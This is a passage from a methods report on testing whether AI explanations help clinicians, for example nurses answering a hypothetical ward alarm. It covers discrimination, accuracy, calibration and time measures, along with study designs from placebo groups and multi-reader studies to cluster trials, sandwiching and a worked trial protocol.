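| Correct decisions | 68 + 8 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 76 to 80, but users are accepting more of both the correct and the incorrect outputs. They would also have made 80 correct decisions if they had accepted all 100 outputs without reading them.

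The last row separates how well users judge from how willing they are to accept. The measure, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. 85% of the area under the curve lies below a point 1.036 standard deviations above the average, so z(85%) is 1.036. Without explanations, d′ is 1.036 − 0.253, or 0.78, and with them it is 1.645 − 0.842, or 0.80. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0.

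The simplest alternative, subtracting one acceptance rate from the other, makes the explanations look worse, because the difference falls from 25 percentage points to 15. The two measures disagree because rates near 100% have little room to differ. Using d′ adjusts for this, but it relies on the assumption that users' impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and it can mislead if they don't. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before seeing the results and publish both acceptance rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

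The rates from Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists give a d′ of about 2 for step-by-step reasons, between 1.4 and 2 for short answers, and at most 0.8 for the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists therefore seem to have been much worse at telling whether the AI's first diagnosis was correct when they saw the list, while step-by-step reasons may not have helped them more than short answers did. Part of the gap may arise because the AI made different mistakes in the three formats.

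An estimate of d′ can be very imprecise because most tests include few wrong outputs. If the invented test consisted of only 100 independent decisions without explanations, the 95% interval around 0.78 would run from about 0.1 to 1.4, mostly because only 20 of the outputs would be wrong. The formula also fails if users accept all or none of the correct outputs, or all or none of the wrong ones. Researchers then have to adjust the rates slightly.

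Users can accept an AI's answer without being influenced by it. A physician who had already diagnosed pneumonia, for example, accepts the AI's "pneumonia" without relying on it. Researchers need to know what she thought beforehand to separate agreement from influence. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* recommends that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation.

Even a clear rise in d′ reflects how users performed with the explanation, not the strength of the explanation alone. An explanation can be strong in the likelihood-ratio sense but leave d′ unchanged if users have no time to read it.

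### Decision accuracy

Patients benefit from correct decisions, so decision accuracy may seem to be the measure that matters most. In the invented test, it is:

share of correct decisions = (share of outputs that are right × share of those accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of those rejected)

The formula includes the AI's accuracy, so an explanation that improves decisions with one AI can make them worse with another. In the table below, the persuasive explanation is the one from the invented test. The discriminating explanation leaves acceptance of right outputs at 85% but lowers acceptance of wrong ones from 60% to 40%, which raises d′ to 1.29.

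| Right outputs in 100 | Correct decisions without an explanation | With the persuasive explanation | With the discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| 80 | 76 | 80 | 80 |
| 70 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 |

When the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, both explanations lead to 80 correct decisions, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them. The persuasive explanation has no benefit when the AI is right in two-thirds of cases, and below that users would do better without it. The discriminating explanation helps in every row, but less than the persuasive one when the AI is right in 90 cases, because almost all of the AI's advice is then worth accepting.

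This matters when a hospital relies on results from elsewhere. The company might have tested its explanations where the AI was right 90% of the time, while differences in the hospital's patients lower that to 60%. The persuasive explanation would then cause a loss of two correct decisions per 100 instead of a gain of seven. The loss could be smaller if users noticed the extra mistakes and became more cautious.

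Accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally. In the invented test, the explanations reduce rejected correct outputs from 12 to 4 but increase accepted wrong ones from 12 to 16. If accepting a wrong output does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanations do more harm than good, even though they raise accuracy. On the invented ward, researchers should therefore count missed patients and unnecessary calls separately.

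The gain in accuracy also depends on the comparison. LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release about the radiology experiment, reports the 12.2-point gain over radiologists who had no AI. A manager who already has the software and is deciding whether to switch on its explanations needs the 7.2-point gain over radiologists who got only the short answer.

### Confidence

A user can make the right decision and still be too sure of it. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. A simple check is:

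overconfidence = average confidence − share of correct decisions

Suppose the users in the invented test were 76% confident on average without explanations, which matched their accuracy. With explanations, their confidence rose to 90% but their accuracy rose only to 80%, leaving them overconfident by ten percentage points. On a real ward, such users might stop asking for second opinions they still need.

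Averages can hide mistakes, because too much confidence in some decisions may cancel out too little in others. Researchers therefore often group decisions by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over the groups of (group's share of all decisions × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|)

Even perfect calibration may be of little use. A physician who is 80% sure of each of 100 decisions and right in 80 has a calibration error of zero, but she can't tell which 20 to check. Suppose a colleague is certain of 50 decisions, all of them right, and 60% sure of the other 50, of which 30 are right. He is just as accurate and well calibrated, but he can find all his mistakes by checking only the 50 decisions he was less sure of.

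The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The physician scores 0.16 and her colleague 0.12. The score also depends on accuracy, so it can improve with explanations even if people haven't become better at knowing when to doubt themselves.

A change in confidence, which Panigutti and colleagues measured, isn't enough to show whether an explanation helped. An explanation that makes a nurse less confident has helped her if her decision was wrong.

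### Time

Researchers usually report time as the average number of seconds per decision, and it should include opening the explanation as well as reading it. Together with accuracy, it gives the price of an improvement:

time per extra correct decision = extra time for all cases ÷ extra correct decisions

If users in the invented test take 30 seconds per case without explanations and 45 seconds with them, the explanations add 25 minutes over 100 cases, or a little over six minutes for each of the four extra correct decisions. The nurse on the invented ward could fully check another patient in that time, so she might do more good without the explanations.

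The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends reporting time, workload, error detection, and whether users accept and reject advice appropriately, as well as users' opinions. Workload needs a separate measure because two explanations can take equally long to follow even when one is much more tiring.

Short reading times are hard to interpret. In Pavia, the two clinicians who talked through their reasoning spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each decision tree. SHAP may have been clearer, or they may have examined it less critically. They often skipped the Bayesian network because they couldn't understand it, which would also shorten the recorded reading time. Talking aloud slowed them down, so these times don't show how long clinicians would take on a ward.

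Clinicians can spend more time on a case without checking the AI's prediction any better. One of the two clinicians spent longer looking at the details of patients for whom the AI was wrong, perhaps because those cases were harder. Each clinician still agreed with nine of the ten predictions they saw, and so accepted at least four of the five wrong ones.

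## Which study designs could test the standard?

An adequate test compares groups that differ only in the explanation, unlike the study in Pavia, in which every clinician saw explanations. The test also needs enough wrong AI outputs to count users' mistakes, and time limits close to those at work.

### Prediction-only and placebo groups

With a prediction-only group, which sees the AI's output without any reasons, researchers can measure how much of a gain comes from the output alone. In the loan application experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw one of two kinds of explanation.

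A group without AI can't replace the prediction-only group. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI was helping them, although the AI was fake. This happened even when researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. Nurses with a new alarm might improve for the same reason, whether or not its screen shows an explanation.

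People may also respond to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people using a library copying machine. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a plain request and 93% agreed when the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

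*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw a real explanation and four of the ten who were told only that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Groups this small could differ by chance, but the result supports the researchers' advice to compare real explanations with placebo explanations as well as with no explanation.

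A good placebo matches the real explanation in length, layout and vocabulary. Eiband and colleagues' placebo was an imperfect match because only the real explanations showed how certain the system was, and the four people who followed the real explanations gave that certainty as their reason. For the invented ward alarm, a placebo could be a paragraph about comparing the patient's vital signs with those of earlier patients. The paragraph would have a strength of exactly 1 if it appeared unchanged with every alert.

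An explanation may still be useful even if a study finds that it does no better than the prediction alone. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not significantly increase how closely participants followed the AI. The paper suggests that the AI's advice alone may already have persuaded most of them as much as anything could. Researchers can check for this in a pilot by seeing whether the prediction-only group still makes many mistakes.

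### Explanations with known faults

Researchers can calculate an explanation's strength from past cases before showing it to anyone, then compare that strength with how much the explanation changes users' judgments. They should also include deliberately faulty explanations. The shuffled insulin explanations that He and colleagues used were absurd by design, so a test should include more believable faults. For example, the ward alarm could show another patient's breathing rate, which a nurse can detect by counting her patient's breaths. It could also show a true but irrelevant measurement, which she can discount only if she knows it means little.

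Faulty explanations can affect how people treat sound ones. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A nurse who catches one faulty explanation may therefore start to doubt all the others. Researchers can avoid this by showing faulty explanations to a separate group or at the end of the session.

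### Wrong outputs and first judgements

Most of the experiments on physicians included too few wrong outputs to measure overreliance well. If users accept about 30% of wrong outputs, researchers need roughly 320 independent decisions about wrong outputs to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) included 76 decisions about unsafe recommendations, two from each of 38 physicians. Researchers also learn less from several decisions by one person than from the same number by different people.

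Festor and colleagues asked each physician to choose a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, to separate agreement with the AI from influence by it. A first judgement can also reveal other changes. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, some people who started with a wrong answer moved to the right one after seeing an explanation of the AI's wrong prediction. Their final answers alone would not have distinguished them from people who were right from the start.

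However, asking for a first judgement can change the final one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. If the ward won't require a first judgement, researchers should ask only a random half of participants for one and check whether the other half perform differently.

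### Time limits and participants

Researchers should assign time limits at random. If they only record how long people take, they can't tell whether more time helps or whether careful people take longer. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their physicians, so their results may not apply to a busy night. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, suggest that a real application might measure, for example, the false positive rate when people have at most two minutes to think. Clark, in *Evaluating Explainable AI for healthcare*, describes a planned study that would record the eye movements and heart rate of intensive care staff in Bristol as they use explanations. One reason for the study is that researchers have seldom measured how clinicians use explanations under time constraints.

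Participants must have the same role and range of experience as the intended users. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 papers from their review because the participants had no relevant knowledge. For example, people without medical training evaluated a breast cancer prediction. A test also needs enough people in each role, because even members of the same profession can respond in opposite ways.

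Nicolson and colleagues had nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations in the form of heat maps and similar images. Adding the explanations reduced one person's average error by 7.1 days but increased another's by 4.6, and four of the ten did worse with them. Neither clinical experience nor prior opinions of AI predicted who would benefit. The 95% interval for the explanations' average effect, calculated from the individual results, runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

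### Proxy tasks and real tasks

The cheapest tests use a proxy, a simpler task that stands in for the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim, as summarised by Buçinca and colleagues, divide evaluations into those with experts doing real tasks, lay people doing simplified tasks, or no people. Lage and colleagues had people use written rules to choose food or medicine for aliens. Because the aliens were imaginary, prior knowledge couldn't affect the results. But physicians and nurses need their medical knowledge to judge a clinical explanation, so this control removes much of what a hospital wants to test.

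Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task with a real task. In both, people saw photographs of meals and explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The explanations were either four similar meals or a list of ingredients. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether the AI would classify a meal as high in fat. In the real task, 102 others judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

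| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: right answers | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Real task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

Accuracy in the proxy task therefore didn't indicate that people would catch more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar meals. People happened to prefer the better explanation in the proxy task, but they preferred the worse one in the real task. The results probably differed because people must study the explanation to do the proxy task, but in the real task they can ignore it and accept the AI's answer.

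When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the similar meals, as participants had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations. The difference between the groups could also come from their backgrounds, since these 11 were mostly graduate students and the others were online workers. Either way, researchers should be cautious about using a think-aloud study to predict what clinicians will do on a ward.

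### Multi-reader studies

In a multi-reader study, several clinicians judge the same set of cases with different kinds of help. This design needs few participants because researchers can compare each clinician with herself. But practice and memory can distort the comparison, especially when everyone sees the explanations last, as they did in the insulin and ultrasound studies.

Researchers can avoid this by giving each clinician an explanation for only some of the cases, chosen at random. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* did this with eight cases per physician, four with arrows pointing to the finding and four without. Each physician saw every case once, so having seen a case before couldn't improve their results with the arrows. A physician could still learn from the arrows and do better on later cases without them, which would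 make the arrows look less useful than they are.

### Simulated wards and eye tracking

A simulated ward is closer to real work. Festor and colleagues used a room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Physicians examined six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, before and after seeing advice on a screen. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The nurse later followed a script urging them to change their minds, but succeeded only 5% of the time.

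The physicians were good at telling unsafe advice from safe advice, but the study can't show whether the explanations helped, because every recommendation came with four of them. Festor and colleagues also made the unsafe doses extreme, because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis. They acknowledge that physicians might stop subtler errors less often.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the same team used eye-tracking glasses to check whether physicians looked to the explanations for help. Only 19 of the physicians had usable data. They made an average of 962 fixations, or pauses of the eye, on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation got about 94 fixations with unsafe advice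 and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to confirm with so few physicians. Physicians' reports of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

Eye tracking can show that a physician never looked at an explanation, which would rule out any effect of its content, but it can't show whether she understood an explanation she did look at. Nagendran and colleagues also point out that a simulation leaves out much of hospital work, such as watching a patient over time and talking to several colleagues. They think these same features make an experiment in a real hospital nearly impossible to standardise, and that such a study would therefore need a very large sample.

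### From silent running to live trials

Silent running, like the manager's trial month, tests software on current patients while hiding its output from staff. *The silent trial* describes how a silent run exposed problems in a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random affected infant above a random unaffected one. The AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After the developers dealt with these changes, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

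Silent running is fairly cheap and safe, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that it captures the mix of patients the software will be used on. It can't show whether explanations help, because clinicians don't see them, but it gives researchers realistic alerts for a later experiment and the counts they need to calculate the strength of each reason. Methods vary widely, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a lack of clear guidelines for such trials.

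The next stage is a small live evaluation, which the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers. A few wards use the software under close supervision, and researchers record what staff do with it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists the evidence available from this stage, including acceptance, edits, overrides and workload. A nurse may override a correct alert, so an override doesn't always mean that staff caught a mistake. Without a comparison group, researchers also can't tell whether the explanations made any difference.

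A cluster trial adds that comparison by randomly assigning whole wards to use the alarm with or without explanations. If single alerts were randomised instead, a nurse could apply what she learned from one explanation to a later alert without one. Randomising wards requires more alerts, because patients and staff on the same ward resemble each other. Suppose 20 wards contribute 200 alerts each, and 2% of the variation in results comes from differences between wards. Statisticians divide the number of alerts by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02, or about 5, so the 4,000 alerts provide only about as much information as 800 independent ones.

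Trials of clinical AI are rare. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers linked only 2.5% of 1,357 devices authorised in the United States to registered prospective trials, and that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, covers 86 randomised trials, 81% of which reported positive primary results. A positive result for a whole system doesn't show how much its explanations contributed.

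### Sandwiching

Another design comes from research on how people can supervise advanced AI on tasks they can't judge well alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tests possible ways to do this with sandwiching, a method Cotra proposed. The AI model sits between non-experts, who have less knowledge of the task than the model, and experts, who can judge its work reliably. The non-experts work with the model without the experts' help, and the experts only score the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by the gap between supervision by non-experts and by experts.

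A hospital study could use junior doctors as the non-experts and senior radiologists as the experts. Suppose the junior doctors judge 60 of 100 scans correctly alone, 66 with an AI's reading, and 75 with the reading and its explanation, while the radiologists judge 90 correctly. The reading alone closes 20% of the gap between the two groups, and adding the explanation raises this to 50%. Reporting these percentages is more informative than reporting that the explanation added nine correct scans, because they also show how much of the gap remains.

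Sandwiching is a good way to test explanations, since hospitals often want them to make up for the absence of a specialist. But the help being tested may not work. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who got extra assistance in judging a language model's answers did no better overall than those who didn't. Experts considered much of the AI-written guidance in the second study unhelpful, so that study was not a strong test of good guidance. Sandwiching also depends on experts being right, which is doubtful for questions such as the best dose in sepsis.

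| Design | Cost | Realism | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | Low | Low | Users have to study explanations that they might ignore at work |
| Multi-reader study | Moderate | Moderate | Practice, memory and learning between conditions |
| Simulated ward with eye tracking | High for each participant | Fairly high | Few participants and unusually obvious mistakes |
| Silent running | Fairly low | High for the software | Nobody sees the explanations |
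| Small live evaluation | High | High | No fair comparison group |
| Cluster trial | Very high | Highest | Too few wards |
| Sandwiching | Moderate | Depends on the task | Experts may be wrong or disagree |

### A protocol for the ward alarm

Suppose the hospital runs the hypothetical alarm for four months without showing its alerts to staff, and collects 400 alerts, 120 real and 280 false. Researchers then recruit 240 nurses, half with less than three years' experience, and randomly assign them to three groups of 80. The first group sees only the alert and its risk score. The second sees these plus a placebo paragraph, and the third sees these plus the three measurements that raised the score most.

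Each nurse judges 20 of the alerts, six real and 14 false, on a computer that shows the patient's record. She has one minute for each of ten alerts and three minutes for each of the other ten, in random order, to decide whether to call the physician. She can ask for a bedside check, such as a new count of the patient's breaths, but it uses up as much of her time as it would on the ward. If she runs out of time, the researchers count it as a call, because she hasn't shown the alert to be false. Each alert appears equally often in every group and under both time limits.

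A random half of the nurses give a first judgement from the record before they see the score and reasons. At the end, the third group judges four extra alerts with another patient's measurements on the screen. The researchers analyse these alerts separately to see how many nurses notice the mismatch.

Physicians and managers need different tasks, since neither group normally answers the alarm.

| | Nurses | Physicians | Managers |
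|---|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Alerts with patient records | Recorded phone calls from a nurse | Files on eight alarms for sale |
| Decision | Call the physician or not | See the patient now or not | Buy the alarm or not |
| What varies | Score alone, placebo or real reasons | The nurse reports the alert alone, with a placebo sentence or with the real reasons | Sales summary alone, with a general account of careful development or with test results and known limits |
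| Time limits | One or three minutes | One or five minutes | Ten minutes or an hour |
| Right answer | Whether the patient got worse | Whether the patient got worse | Whether the alarm later worked in silent running at similar hospitals |

#### The pass mark

The primary outcome for nurses is the share of real alerts for which they call minus the share of false ones. The reasons pass only if this difference is larger in the third group than in each of the other two, with the 95% interval for each comparison above zero. The reasons fail if the share of real alerts for which nurses call is at least five percentage points lower among those who see the reasons than in either other group. The researchers publish these rules before the first nurse takes part.

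The number of nurses depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting, here 15 percentage points. Suppose nurses call for about 80% of real alerts and 60% of false ones. The difference between two groups then has a standard error of about 4.6 points:

standard error² = 2 × (0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 6 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 14 + 0.15²) ÷ 80 + 0.2² ÷ 120 + 0.2² ÷ 280

The first two terms in the brackets allow for chance in a nurse's 20 answers. The 0.15 is the assumed standard deviation (15 points) in nurses' true ability to tell real alerts from false ones. The 0.2 is the assumed variation (20 points) in the benefit of the reasons from one alert to another. With these figures, each comparison has about a 90% chance of detecting a true benefit of 15 points, and the chance of detecting it in both comparisons is at least 80%.

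The required sample size depends heavily on how much nurses are assumed to vary. If they varied by 30 points instead of 15, each group would need about 160 people. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the effect of explanations varied between clinicians by about 4.3 days, three times the average benefit, so a pilot should measure this variation first. The large pool of alerts makes the results more precise. If all 240 nurses judged the same 20 alerts, differences between alerts alone would give a standard error of almost ten points, and adding nurses wouldn't reduce it.

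The test has two weaknesses that more careful planning can't remove. It could reliably detect a difference between the benefits at one and three minutes only if that difference were about 19 points or more, and it can't establish that the reasons are safe. A benefit of nine points, about the smallest that could pass, might spare the physician six unnecessary calls in 100 alerts. If missing a deteriorating patient is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary call, dismissing one percentage point more of the real alerts would cancel that benefit. Ruling out a loss that small would take about 20,000 decisions about real alerts in each group, so the hospital would have to keep counting missed patients after it switched the reasons on.

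### When the test differs from the ward

Wrong outputs are plentiful for this alarm but rare for many imaging systems. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, researchers need about 16,000 cases to observe 320 decisions about wrong outputs. Adding wrong outputs reduces the number of cases needed but can change how people behave. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust. The best compromise is probably to give different groups different error rates, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, and check whether users catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. A hospital could also add a few past cases with known errors to radiologists' ordinary work, if the radiologists had agreed and a supervisor revealed each test case before anyone acted on it.

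Participants who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than usual. The hospital can estimate this effect by comparing the test with its records of live use. If nurses open the full explanation for 90% of alerts in the test but only 20% on the ward, the test overstates how much the explanation can help on the ward. Giving participants other work during the test, such as answering calls about other patients, would make their attention more realistic. In long sessions, participants may check less carefully than usual, since *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* suggests that repetitive decisions may lead people to adopt a quick rule for using or ignoring explanations.

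The software may also change during a long study, as the kidney model had to. For a short experiment, researchers can use one fixed version. In a cluster trial, they can record which version produced each alert and introduce any change on all wards at the same time, so the groups remain comparable. If a change affects the explanations, the earlier results may no longer apply, and the hospital should repeat at least the nurses' test.

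Finally, clinicians may disagree about which outputs were right, especially for patients who recovered after early treatment. Researchers can define deterioration in advance, for example as an emergency call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and ask three clinicians who haven't seen the alerts to review the doubtful cases. They should report the results with and without the cases the reviewers disagree on. Random mistakes in these labels make an explanation look less useful than it is. If 10% of the alerts labelled real were false and 10% of those labelled false were real, a true benefit of 15 percentage points would appear as 12. Mistakes that favour the AI are worse, and could occur if reviewers had seen its reasons and wrongly labelled its false alerts as real.
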